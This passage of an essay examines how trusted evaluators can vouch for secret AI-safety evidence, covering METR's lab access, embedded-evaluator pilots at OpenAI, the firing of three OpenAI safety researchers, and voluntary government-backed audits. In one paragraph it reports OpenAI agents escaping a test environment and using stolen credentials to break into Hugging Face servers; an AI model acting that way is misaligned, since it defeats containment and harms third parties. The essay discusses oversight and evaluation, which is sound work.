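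How far Bob should update on Carol's report depends on how often she would call weak reasons strong. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 30% chance that Alice's reasons are strong, and that Carol would call them strong 80% of the time if they were. If she would also call weak reasons strong 10% of the time, her report should raise Bob's estimate to 77%. If she is a friend of Alice's who would call weak reasons strong 60% of the time, it should raise his estimate only to 36%.

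Vaniver doubted that people like Carol exist. She has to know enough to judge the evidence, have no reason to favour either side, and keep the secret. Many people with the right knowledge work for a developer, hope to, or have close friends who do.

In AI, organisations have since taken on something like Carol's role. For METR's May 2026 report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their confidential evidence METR could include in the public report, but they did not control its conclusions. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), this depth of access let it bound the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. METR is funded by donations, though the companies supply the access and computing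 credit it needs for its tests.

METR's work is mostly about danger, but its October study of Anthropic bears directly on timelines. In it, METR told readers whether the evidence Anthropic had removed mattered.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 several leading developers promised to give outside evaluators much the same access as employees have. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that would start.

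Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, is to place six people at OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement that lets Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a practice it calls "meta-transparency". Davis had asked individuals to do the same by telling listeners how they were filtering what they said. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter, narrower pilot, in which Transluce spends six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.

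This may be less than OpenAI promised. Altman had pledged "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's pledge. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that such schemes might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings when making decisions.

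### The OpenAI dismissals

Carol can judge only what Alice's side tells her, so the method depends on employees being free to talk to her. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how easily this can go wrong.

In July OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In a letter to OpenAI dated 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited new reporting and research suggesting that the company might have limited the independent audit.

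On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the investigation, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on it. Jasmine Wang had managed safety programmes.

OpenAI said that the three researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told *Fortune* it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI also said in a statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," as quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026).

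The three gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, in person but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, which he described as his job. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and had reported within minutes that she had opened a sensitive message by accident. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

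In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the company was making up its rules for the investigation as it went along, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. They denied leaking to the press. They asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and feared it would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or reducing what auditors could see.

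Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it could not reveal without exposing confidential information or employees' private affairs, which would put it in Alice's position. Or it may have wanted Korbak to be less candid with METR than he thought his job required. No one trusted by both sides has examined the evidence and reported on it.

OpenAI included METR in its November pilot, so their work together continued. But the dismissals, whatever the reason for them, could still make remaining staff more guarded. Employees who don't know what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less, and the evaluator may never learn what they omitted. A written list of who may know what, like Conjecture's, would have left less room for this dispute.

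### Outside auditors

The American government is now encouraging more companies to let outsiders check their work. On 3 December 2026 officials from President Trump's AI task force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had signed a safety accord with him in September. The companies agreed that by 31 December each would set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that they also set January dates for standards of control and board reviews.

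The accord is voluntary. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as nonbinding. Companies face no penalty for missing a deadline, according to Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026).

Bob has less reason to trust an auditor hired by a company than an evaluator funded by donations, because the company may be able to replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes. How much outsiders learn from an audit will depend largely on what the contract allows the auditor to publish. Outsiders will learn little if the auditor reports only to the company, but if the auditor can publish its conclusions and say what the company withheld, they can update their beliefs even when the evidence stays secret.
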